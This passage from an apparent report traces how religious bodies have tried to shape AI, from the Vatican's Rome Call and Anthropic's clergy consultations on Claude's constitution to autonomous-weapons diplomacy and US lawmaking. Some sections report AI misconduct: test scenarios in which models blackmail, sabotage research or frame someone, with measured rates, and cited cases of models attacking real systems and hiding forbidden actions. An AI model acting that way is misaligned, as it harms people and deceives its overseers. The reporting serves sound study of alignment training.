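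Facial recognition allows the best comparison between companies that signed the Call and companies that did not. In June 2020, four months after the launch, IBM made its announcement and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. Both had signed a text that singled out facial recognition. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its system in the same week, and Google had held back a general facial recognition service since 2018. The nationwide protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd explain the timing much better than the Call does. In its letter to Congress, IBM cited its own principles and the need for racial justice. Brad Smith had been asking for regulation of facial recognition since 2018, so on this point the Call matched what one of its signatories already wanted.

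Smith had another chance to invoke the Call in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith cited the company's terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. If the Call shaped Microsoft's decisions, this would have been a natural time for Smith, who signed it, to mention it.

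The first principle, transparency, did not stop companies from selling models that nobody can fully explain. Benanti had told reporters in 2020 that the most efficient algorithms are "the ones we understand the least". Three years later Microsoft put a large language model from OpenAI into its Bing search engine, though neither company could fully explain why the model produced a particular answer. Either the words "in principle" excuse such products, or the principle did not affect one of Microsoft's most important decisions about AI.

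Signing may have had smaller effects that outsiders cannot see. An engineer at IBM might have used the Call to win an argument about a product, or a manager might have used it to keep an ethics team that would otherwise have lost its budget. If the foundation published the reports that signatories promise to make, researchers could check whether any of the steps in them began after the company signed and went further than what its competitors were doing.

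### Whether its wording reached the law

Some of the Call's 2020 demands later appeared in binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

Both ideas were already in official texts, however. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Call's proposed duty of explanation is so similar that the drafters probably had this law in mind. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in its guidelines that people should know when they are interacting with AI. The AI Act cites those guidelines but not the Rome Call. In May 2019, 42 countries endorsed principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries,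 that covered fairness, transparency, security and accountability.

Francis and the foundation have used the word "algorethics" for years, but few people outside the Vatican's circle use it. If it appeared in a law, that would suggest where lawmakers got the idea, which common words such as "transparency" cannot do. The AI Act does not contain the word "algorethics".

The Call may have helped Benanti, one of its main proponents, gain a seat on the UN's new advisory body on AI. The secretary-general appointed him in October 2023. He could explain the Call to the other members, much as the Jesuits at the International Labour Organization explained church teaching to their colleagues. But he was one of 38 members, and the body could only make recommendations.

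### Publicity or a first step

Within days of the Call's launch, critics accused the companies of using it for publicity. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the Call's values were already common in corporate programs, including Microsoft's own. It repeated a wider charge that companies engage in "ethics washing", adopting vague principles to deflect criticism and persuade governments that they can police themselves.

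Stanford Law School's *Trust Without Teeth* (2026) criticizes a proposed voluntary bill of rights for AI in European health care because patients would have no right to sue even if every hospital faithfully adopted it. Similarly, if a Rome Call signatory's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has no claim under the Call and nobody at the foundation to complain to.

The companies gained something by signing. Robbins met the pope on the day he signed for Cisco. In the signing announcement, Salesforce's president cited the company's AI product, Agentforce, as a trusted innovation. Paglia had said that joining would involve costs, but no signatory has publicly identified a sale it lost or a product it withdrew because of the Call.

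The more serious part of the charge, that pledges delay regulation, has less support in this case. The European Commission was already preparing AI legislation when the Call appeared, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Nothing suggests that legislators did less because Microsoft and IBM had signed the Call, which probably had too little effect on policy to delay regulation much.

The organizers reply that people need a common language before they can agree on rules. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia calls the signing "a starting point" and the text a first attempt at ethical criteria with shared values. Leo XIII's standard for wages gives this reply some support, since others later turned it into amounts and statutes. But governments and companies already had a common language for AI ethics in 2020, including the OECD's principles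 and Microsoft's. They lacked definitions, tests and inspectors, and the Call supplied none of these. AI and Faith complains that the Call defines reliability only by saying systems must work reliably.

The reply is more convincing for religious bodies. Without the Academy, rabbis, Muslim scholars, Buddhists and Hindus would probably not have signed the same text on AI by 2024. A later statement by Christian and Jewish leaders cites the Call in asking that AI stay safe and under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In November 2026 the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed an agreement to cooperate on AI, according to the RenAIssance Foundation. A coalition of this kind could help with lobbying, as the alliance of Catholics and Protestants did in the debt campaign, if its members agreed on a specific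 request.

The Vatican has since begun to ask for more than signatures. *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Leo XIV, in his encyclical, calls on legislators to set age limits for children and hold platforms accountable, and argues that data should not belong entirely to private companies. It also reports plans to found a permanent association on AI and peace at the end of a symposium in Rome that September. A legal age limit would apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta whether or not they had signed a pledge, and a regulator could fine them for ignoring it.

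## Religious advisers inside AI companies

Anthropic has not signed the Rome Call, but it has asked clergy and theologians to comment on the document it uses to train its Claude models. Labor history offers no close parallel to this kind of influence. When Leo XIII wrote that wages must support a frugal worker, any employer could ignore him. An AI company can turn a sentence about good conduct into thousands of practice examples and train a model on them until its behavior changes. A sentence suggested by a priest might therefore affect millions of conversations without a vote in any parliament, but only if the company accepts it and the training works in situations nobody planned for.

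### From the Minerva Dialogues to Claude's constitution

Vatican officials have been meeting AI developers for about ten years. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), people from IBM, Microsoft, Google and other companies came to conferences and to private meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. In March 2023 Pope Francis told participants that data alone cannot measure a person's worth. The meetings gave church officials and engineers a chance to get to know one another. Because the meetings were private, outsiders cannot tell whether any company changed a product as a result.

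Bishop Paul Tighe, who attended the 2023 meeting, is secretary of the Vatican department for culture and education and helped write *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI. He is one of 16 people outside Anthropic whom Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank for detailed feedback or discussion in *Claude's Constitution*, the model constitution the company published in January 2026. The 16 also include Father Brendan McGuire and Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a center of Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that McGuire is a pastor in Los Altos, in Silicon Valley, and has a master's degree in computer science and math. Most of the others are known for work on AI safety, law or philosophy.

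In the constitution, Askell and colleagues set a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefer good values and judgment to strict rules. They worry that a model trained to follow a rule even where it makes no sense will draw the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person asking. Green calls the constitution's approach "very much a virtue ethics perspective". Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do, and Catholic moral theology has drawn on it since the Middle Ages.

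### The meetings of 2026

Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who later spoke at the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical, began contacting religious thinkers in fall 2025. In late March 2026, about 15 Christians met with the company in San Francisco. Greg Cootsona, who runs the interfaith group AI and Faith, recalls in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that staff told him the questions had "become too big for us". A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. By May, scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups had taken part, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

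The staff explained how the models work, and the visitors responded. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan of the University of Notre Dame recalls questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read. One participant told Business Report (2026) that most of the time at the March meeting went to Olah's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. Scientific American reports that participants understood they were there to help refine the constitution. But Green remembers that people at his meeting were unsure what to do with the information afterward.

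Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, according to the Associated Press report *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026). The Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome has held two forums for AI companies and Catholic organizations. Anthropic is unusual because the named reviewers of a text it uses in training include clergy.

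### Looking for a passage that changed

Nobody appears to have identified a passage in the constitution that a religious reviewer changed. The National Catholic Reporter says several Catholics "contributed to its drafting", but Askell and colleagues list them only as commenters. They describe their own colleagues' contributions more specifically, reporting, for example, that Olah drafted much of the material on the nature and psychology of models and that Evan Hubinger helped with the language on a training technique. They also credit Claude models with some first-draft text, but do not attribute any wording to an outsider.

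A researcher could narrow the search for the reviewers' influence by comparing the January text with an earlier version and asking reviewers which additions they had suggested. In late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, which became known as the soul document. *Claude's new constitution*, a post by Anthropic employees Zac and Drake, says the January text keeps almost all of that document and is more than twice as long. The preference for character over rules is weak evidence of religious influence, because Anthropic had a project on Claude's character by 2023 and a secular philosopher could have recommended the same approach.

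A resemblance to religious teaching is unreliable evidence of religious influence here, as it is for labor laws. Askell and colleagues write that Claude may have to face the loss of its memory, or its own retirement, without the religious traditions that have comforted humans. A priest might have suggested that sentence, but so might anyone who has seen religion comfort people in grief.

Better evidence comes from the question of whether Claude has any wellbeing, on which the company kept its own position. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues say they do not know, and they apologize to Claude for any unnecessary harm in case it does. Four months later Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain". Tighe and McGuire may not have objected to the passage in January, but if they did, they didn't get it removed.

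### From the text to the model's behavior

If a reviewer did change the constitution, the new wording would matter only if it affected what Claude does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic makes the constitution affect Claude's behavior. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had a Claude model write situations in which a user asks for advice on a hard problem, such as a dispute over the copyright in AI-generated work. The model improved each question, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. The researchers then trained a model on the finished conversations.

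Suppose a priest had persuaded Anthropic to add a sentence about mercy toward people who admit wrongdoing. In one of these conversations, a user might ask what to do about a colleague who has confessed to padding an expense claim. When rewriting the answer, the model would be given the sentence about mercy and might suggest letting the colleague repay the money before anyone calls the police. After training on many such examples, the model might give similar advice to real users, including those who had never heard of the priest.

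Kutasov and colleagues measured the results with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The training examples described situations different from those in the tests, except in the first two rows of the table.

| What the model trained on | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | Fell from 22% to 15% |
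| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics and values | Fell to about 3% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | Fell close to zero |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories of AIs behaving well | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

The advice conversations worked as well as a set of scenarios that closely resembled the tests and was 28 times as large. Without the final rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The benefit of the documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

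This is strong evidence that training on a constitution can change a model's conduct, but it doesn't show that religious advice improved the constitution, because Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of teaching the text, not versions of it. Historians can't rerun the 1890s without *Rerum Novarum*, but an AI company can come close to that kind of test. Anthropic could test a religious contribution directly by training two copies of a small model, one with a reviewer's passage and one without. It does not appear to have published such an experiment.

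The closest thing to a documented case of advice changing behavior came from another session, with scholars who study neuroscience and character formation. They repeatedly discussed the mentor or sponsor who helps a person resist pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude often used it just before taking a consequential action, and misconduct was markedly lower on several internal tests. Anthropic did not say whether the scholars were religious, and in May it had not determined how much of the benefit came from pausing alone. The tool was an experiment, and Anthropic did not say that it had added it to its products.

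Anthropic's later assessment of its training is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites serious misbehavior by Claude and other models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

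The two reports are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older models and a limited set of tests, and they too found that training on scenarios close to a test could improve the score without reducing misconduct elsewhere. A trained model also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character in the constitution. A reviewer's sentence could therefore shape the advice Claude gives about a dishonest colleague but have no effect when Claude works alone on a long programming task.

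### Decisions to delay or restrict a model

Anthropic does not appear to have cited religious advice as a reason for delaying or restricting a model. In February 2025 it held back a new version of Claude after trials indicated that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Olah began approaching religious thinkers months later.

A year later, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Donald Trump canceled the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. The Vatican had also warned against autonomous weapons, and Catholic scholars, including Green, later supported Anthropic in court. But Green pointed out that the company had not permanently ruled out such weapons and objected only because the technology was not yet reliable. A moral objection to letting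 machines decide whom to kill would apply even if the technology were reliable.

In May the company said the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviors it tests for. It did not mention decisions about whether to build a model or when to release one. This resembles a mill owner asking a priest how foremen should treat the workers, but setting the mill's hours alone.

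### Whether a company can extract morals from religion

The anthropologist Webb Keane of the University of Michigan objects to how he thinks the companies view religion. Believers live in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways that cannot be separated from ritual, doctrine and relationships, he told Fauria, though people often think of a religion as a rule book. That idea best fits religions based on scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that tries to extract moral principles from religion may therefore favor those traditions and distort others.

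Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, adds that even the usual list of world religions is partly a European invention. Buddhists and Hindus did not think of themselves as belonging to separate religions with clear boundaries until European scholars described them that way. A company can invite one representative from each religion on the list and still misunderstand what many people in their communities practice.

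These criticisms apply most directly to the approach of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Traditions contradict each other, so their average may be a view that nobody holds. For example, the Catholic Church always forbids assisted suicide, while some Protestant churches accept it in certain cases. A chatbot that took a middle position would satisfy neither. Somebody at OpenAI would also still have to choose the weights. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, warns that AI often "just throws it all together" and loses what is distinctive about each tradition.

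Anthropic replies that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". This answers part of Keane's objection, since religious communities do form character through practice and relationships as well as rules. But the reminder tool shows how much can be lost when such a practice is adapted for an AI. A mentor knows the person, notices excuses and may be disappointed, whereas Anthropic kept only a short text that Claude can call up when it chooses.

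The order of the consultations also favored Christians. Askell and colleagues thank two clergy, both Catholic, and everyone at the March meeting was Christian. Most other traditions appear to have joined the discussion after the January text was finished. The company plans to keep revising the constitution, so rabbis, Sikhs and Hindus may have more influence on the next version. Sullivan, who attended one of the Christian meetings, found the company's interest in religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies.

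### Secrecy and the final say

Many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company asked them to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. For *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part in the company's efforts. Their accounts give a good idea of the discussions, but they are not a record of what the advisers recommended and what the company did about it.

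Some critics think the setting made it hard for religious advisers to stay independent. In a post quoted by the Catholic commentator Hale (2026) in *NYT*, the theologian David Decosimo complained that Anthropic imposed secrecy on religious leaders while "wining & dining them to the max". Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging such companies by their actions and business incentives, whatever their intentions. In response to the charge of "ethics washing", Green says that Anthropic seems sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not.

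Green may well be right about sincerity, but a sincere company can still ignore its advisers. Anthropic does not need bishops to calm the public, whereas some governments in Anna Grzymala-Busse's study did. It can stop inviting them, and they have no vote on its constitution, just as the Jesuits at the International Labour Organization had no vote on conventions.

Olah himself has made the best case for stronger outside scrutiny. Speaking beside the pope in May, he said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Guests who have signed a confidentiality agreement are badly placed to play that role in public.

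Anthropic could solve much of this problem without revealing any research. When American regulators propose a rule, they usually publish the comments they receive and respond to the important ones. For each revision of the constitution, the company could likewise list what the reviewers proposed, what it accepted and why it rejected the rest. Readers could then see whether the religious reviewers had changed anything.

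### The dispute over AI consciousness

Dias reports that the company used the meetings to learn how to apply moral wisdom to its models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed at a dinner in April that the staff were "relating to it like a conscious being". On this subject, the company seems to have influenced its advisers more than the reverse. Many of the thinkers Dias interviewed had arrived skeptical and left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few became convinced.

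The emphasis varied between meetings. Green said sentience was not central in March, although participants discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". Some Anthropic staff did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful.

The company also tried to influence the Vatican. According to Hale's summary of the Times report, Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of its passage on machine consciousness. He and his team then privately urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously. Leo XIV kept the passage, and Olah attended anyway. He told the audience that his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this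 meant.

Altman responded on 3 October 2026, days after the Times published its report. He wrote that he was very uneasy about people giving AI models a kind of religious power, or giving up their own judgment to rely on them, and called this a real safety issue, according to 金融界's *Anthropic被曝密会宗教领袖讨论Claude意识问题，OpenAI奥尔特曼发声批评* (2026). He did not name Anthropic, according to the Chinese newspaper 环球时报's *大模型在屏幕上连续输出了近50组“我是个耻辱”的文字……美AI巨头被爆猛料！* (2026). The same article reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned that training AI as if it were conscious is itself dangerous and could make it harder to control.

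Altman's concern about judgment is reasonable, though he runs Anthropic's main rival and so has a commercial reason to criticize it. Asking a rabbi for advice does not give a chatbot religious authority, but a believer who hears from a trusted pastor that Claude may have a soul could start to treat its answers as wiser than they are. Anthropic could reduce that risk by keeping the question of what Claude is separate from whether its advice is good, because being conscious is neither necessary for giving useful answers nor a guarantee that they are right.

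Advising on Claude's character also takes attention away from AI's effects on people. Some participants told Dias that Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. At the Vatican, however, Olah began with people who may lose their work to AI, and said that nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains with poor countries. These problems are much closer to what Leo XIII wrote about in 1891, and rewriting Claude's constitution would do little to solve them. Anthropic said in May that many of its later conversations would turn to work, institutions and the distribution of power. Advisers on those subjects would have to ask what the company owes other people, as well as how its model should behave.

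## Churches and governments on AI

Anthropic can stop listening to its religious advisers at any time, but it has to obey the law. Religious bodies have therefore also taken their concerns about AI to the United Nations, European treaty negotiators and the US Congress. They have sometimes got the outcome they wanted, but secular groups were nearly always asking for the same thing, often earlier. Nobody appears to have traced a clause of any AI treaty or statute to a religious body.

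### The Holy See and autonomous weapons

The Holy See's most specific request concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The Holy See has joined the convention, so its diplomats take part in the talks as state representatives. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) cites a paper they submitted in December 2021 on turning ethical concerns about these weapons into working rules. In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, asked the UN for talks on a binding pact and for a moratorium until those talks finished, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for lethal* (2023).

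In June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. He urged the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them, a statement the Holy See (2024) repeated at the Geneva talks that August. The G7 leaders' joint statement called for responsible military use of AI that complied with international law, but it did not propose a ban.

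A moratorium is much more precise than most papal requests on AI. Anyone can see whether negotiations have opened, and a government that accepted a moratorium would know what to stop building. The hard part is defining how much human control is enough. For this, the Holy See (2025) used the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and diplomats had been arguing about for a decade.

Others called for a ban on autonomous weapons before the Holy See did. A coalition of secular and religious organizations launched the campaign Stop Killer Robots in 2013. By 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was urging countries to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that work without human control. The Holy See's later statements mostly endorse his plan. In May 2025 its delegation said that it "strongly supports" a prohibition by 2026, the deadline Guterres had proposed, and in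 another statement the Holy See explicitly welcomed the secretary-general's recommendation.

The plan has made little progress. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In early September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, delegates were still discussing a new draft report; Stop Killer Robots' *Research and resources* lists statements on it. The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has passed resolutions on these weapons since 2023, and 166 countries voted for the one in December 2024. But the resolutions are not binding. Austria led the work on them and the Holy See has no vote in the Assembly, so the count would probably have been much the same without the Holy See.

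When the Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium on AI weapons in February 2026, the United States was pursuing a policy of faster AI development, including autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The Holy See could still join a treaty that the military powers rejected, as it did with the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. It ratified that treaty on the day it opened for signature, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

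The Holy See, along with many others, has therefore helped to keep autonomous weapons on the agenda. It has not visibly supplied the content of a rule, and no binding rule exists yet.

### Francis's call for a treaty and the one Europe negotiated

In December 2023, in his message for the church's annual World Day of Peace, Pope Francis asked governments to adopt a binding international treaty on how AI is developed and used. The Council of Europe had already been negotiating such a treaty for more than a year, with the Holy See taking part, and the EU had reached a political deal on its AI Act only days before. In September 2024, the UN's members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that promised a scientific panel on AI and regular talks between governments. They did not open negotiations on a general AI treaty in response to Francis's request.

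The Holy See had an unusual advantage in the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty because it took part as a state. It was one of eleven non-member states involved, including the United States, Canada and Japan. In early 2023, at the United States' request, the negotiators moved the drafting into a closed group of states that might join the treaty. This excluded campaign groups from the drafting, but the Holy See was entitled to stay.

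The treaty shows no clear effect of this access. It obliges its members to respect human dignity and individual autonomy when AI is used, and dignity is the central idea in Catholic writing on AI. But dignity also appears in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a human rights organization would have included it anyway. To show that the Holy See changed any of the text, a researcher would need its drafting proposals or the recollections of other delegates.

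The treaty also excludes national defense, the subject on which the Holy See has been most definite, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defense. The treaty lets governments choose how to deal with private companies, which disappointed campaigners who wanted companies to have the same duties as public bodies. The Holy See was not among the first signatories in September 2024. Its negotiators may have improved the text in ways the public cannot see, but the treaty would very probably exist in much the same form without them.

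### How Washington responded to the encyclical

In his encyclical of May 2026, Leo XIV called for "adequate regulatory tools" to curb the distorting effects of technological power. Within about a week, the Jesuits of the United States and Canada wrote to congressional leaders about the encyclical's implications for AI policy (Desciak 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*).

The politicians' positions that autumn looked much as they had before the encyclical. Scanlon (2026), in *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*, reported in September that President Trump had largely rejected calls for guardrails, arguing that the United States would otherwise have to catch up with China. Some Republicans in Congress agreed with him and wanted companies to regulate themselves, while some Democrats wanted legislation. Scanlon traced that month's debate to technology executives who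 had called for a slowdown, rather than to the pope. If that is right, the encyclical was at most a secondary reason why AI was on the congressional agenda.

The encyclical had a clearer effect on the American bishops, who had already taken up the subject. *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), records that six of the conference's committee chairmen wrote to Congress in June 2025, eleven months before the encyclical. They set out principles for AI in family life, work, health care, education, politics, war and the environment. The bishops' Labor Day statement that year was about AI and workers' rights. But these were statements of principle, and the bishops had no body devoted to following them up.

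The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) set up a task force on AI on 16 September 2026 under Bishop Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San Jose covers much of Silicon Valley. *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (USCCB, 2026) presents it as a response to Pope Leo's appeal for cooperation, though the bishops' spokesperson also mentioned "recent events". The conference's leaders met technology companies the same day, and more than a dozen bishops then went to the Capitol to ask for AI guardrails and the Kids Online Safety Act.

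The bill was a safe choice for the bishops, who were joining a large secular coalition. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had campaigned for it for years, as had pediatricians. Senators first introduced the bill in 2022, mainly with social media in mind, and it would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The bishops came on a day when members were preparing to leave Washington until after the November elections, so any vote would have to wait until then.

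The bishops have not yet made a request this definite about AI itself. Cantú told his colleagues in November that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI" and track AI's effects on workers, according to the Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). A legislator who agreed would still need to know which systems the guardrails should cover and what they should forbid. John A. Ryan supplied that kind of detail on wages after years of studying economics. The task force has three academic consultants. In a video, Cantú conceded that people who doubt how much bishops know about technology are right, but said the bishops were "learning quickly".

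The bishops have more direct power over Catholic money and hospitals than over Congress. In November they also changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions use, to exclude companies whose AI products "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The conference promised to press companies to protect children online and support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The effect of the exclusion will depend on whether anyone lists the companies that fail the test. Selling shares does little to a large company if other investors buy them, but shareholders who keep theirs can propose resolutions and question executives.

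The bishops could have more influence through Catholic hospitals, which treat more than one in seven American patients each day, according to the Catholic Health Association figures cited by the Associated Press. These hospitals already have to follow the bishops' directives on medical ethics. If the bishops added a rule that a doctor or nurse must review any treatment decision made with AI, software companies selling to these hospitals would have to design their products accordingly. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist who advises the task force, says his main concern is keeping human beings at the center of health care. The bishops have not announced such a rule, but they could adopt one without congressional approval.

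### Southern Baptists and a letter to Trump

American Protestants made formal statements on AI before most Catholic bishops did. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution that The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* calls the first definitive statement on the ethics of AI by a national denomination. The convention's policy office then wrote to members of Congress, asking them to "proactively assess and develop policy solutions" that respected the God-given dignity of human beings (ERLC 2023). The convention's leaders could cite more than 13 million members in about 50,000 congregations, but a resolution does not bind those self-governing congregations, let alone their members' votes.

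Congress has passed no general AI law since, and some of the denomination's later work has been about AI in churches, which Southern Baptists can decide on for themselves. In June 2026 its publishing arm led a statement to guide pastors in using AI (Waggoner, 2026, *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry*). Delegates at that month's annual meeting passed a resolution on the importance of in-person church as technology grows (Baptist Messenger, 2026).

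In May 2025 a smaller group of evangelicals wrote to President Trump about AI. The letter came from Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two ministers with long-standing ties to him. They supported powerful tools that could cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as quoted in TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They asked him to set up an advisory council, or give the job to an existing one, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims of deep* counted 18 signatories. One was the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

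Moore had served on an evangelical advisory board during Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. These ties gave them a good chance of being heard, but no way to pressure him. They wrote as supporters, signing off "Respectfully and with Admiration", and did not suggest that Trump would lose evangelical votes if he ignored them. Two months later the White House published an AI plan of more than 90 measures to achieve "global dominance in AI", according to Catholic News Agency's *White House releases U.S. plan for AI as Catholics say it must*. That aim suggests that Trump did not want to slow the development of smarter-than-human machines.

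The letter's warning about uncontrollable machines is also closer to the language of AI safety campaigners than to that of earlier church statements. The text of Moore and Rodriguez's letter appears in *Christianity in the Age of AI* on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a secular group that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Evangelical leaders may have reached the same view independently. But they may also have adopted it from secular campaigners, as Ryan took much of his economics from secular reformers and brought it into the church.

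### The fight over state AI laws

Religious groups came closest to a clear victory in 2025, when they opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had put into that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that wanted the money would have had to give up its AI rules. The National Association of Evangelicals objected to this condition in *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence*. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

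The vote was too lopsided to have depended on the churches. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had rallied against the moratorium. Four days before the vote, a group of Republican governors (2025) sent congressional leaders a letter that praised the rest of the budget bill but objected that this provision would undo the states' work to protect people from the misuse of AI. The proposal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, saying that it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, nearly every senator had a reason to vote against it.

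The same bill offers a rough test of what religious opposition could do alone. Catholic bishops and Latino evangelical leaders had written jointly to the Senate to oppose it, according to The Christian Post's *Catholic bishops, Evangelical Latino group oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. They objected to its immigration provisions, its weakening of programs for the poor, and its section on AI. Congress dropped the AI moratorium but passed the immigration enforcement money and the cuts to health and food programs. Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium but mostly supported the rest of the bill, so the religious leaders got what they wanted only where they had powerful Republican allies.

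Supporters of the moratorium tried again that November, this time with Trump's public support. They hoped to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. On 24 November a group of faith leaders wrote to the leaders of both parties to object. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, gives their number as 43. The signatories included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Latter-day Saints, nearly twenty rabbis and the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group.

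Their main argument resembles subsidiarity, but they based it on the American founders, not the popes. "Those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs," they wrote in the letter, published by the secular advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2025)). They said they would welcome a strong federal framework if it added to state laws instead of replacing them. They wanted it to protect children, stop people from using AI to make sexual images of others without consent, and defend workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making". These requests were more specific than the bishops' call for guardrails. Congress had already passed a law on sexual images, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May. It makes publishing such images without consent a crime, including when they are AI-generated.

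Congress left the override out of the defense bill in December. Again, the faith leaders were not the only ones asking for this. A day after their letter, the association of state attorneys general announced that 36 of its members had made the same request (NAAG, 2025). The faith leaders probably made it a little harder to portray the opposition as hostile to business or to Trump, but Republican attorneys general and governors had already done that.

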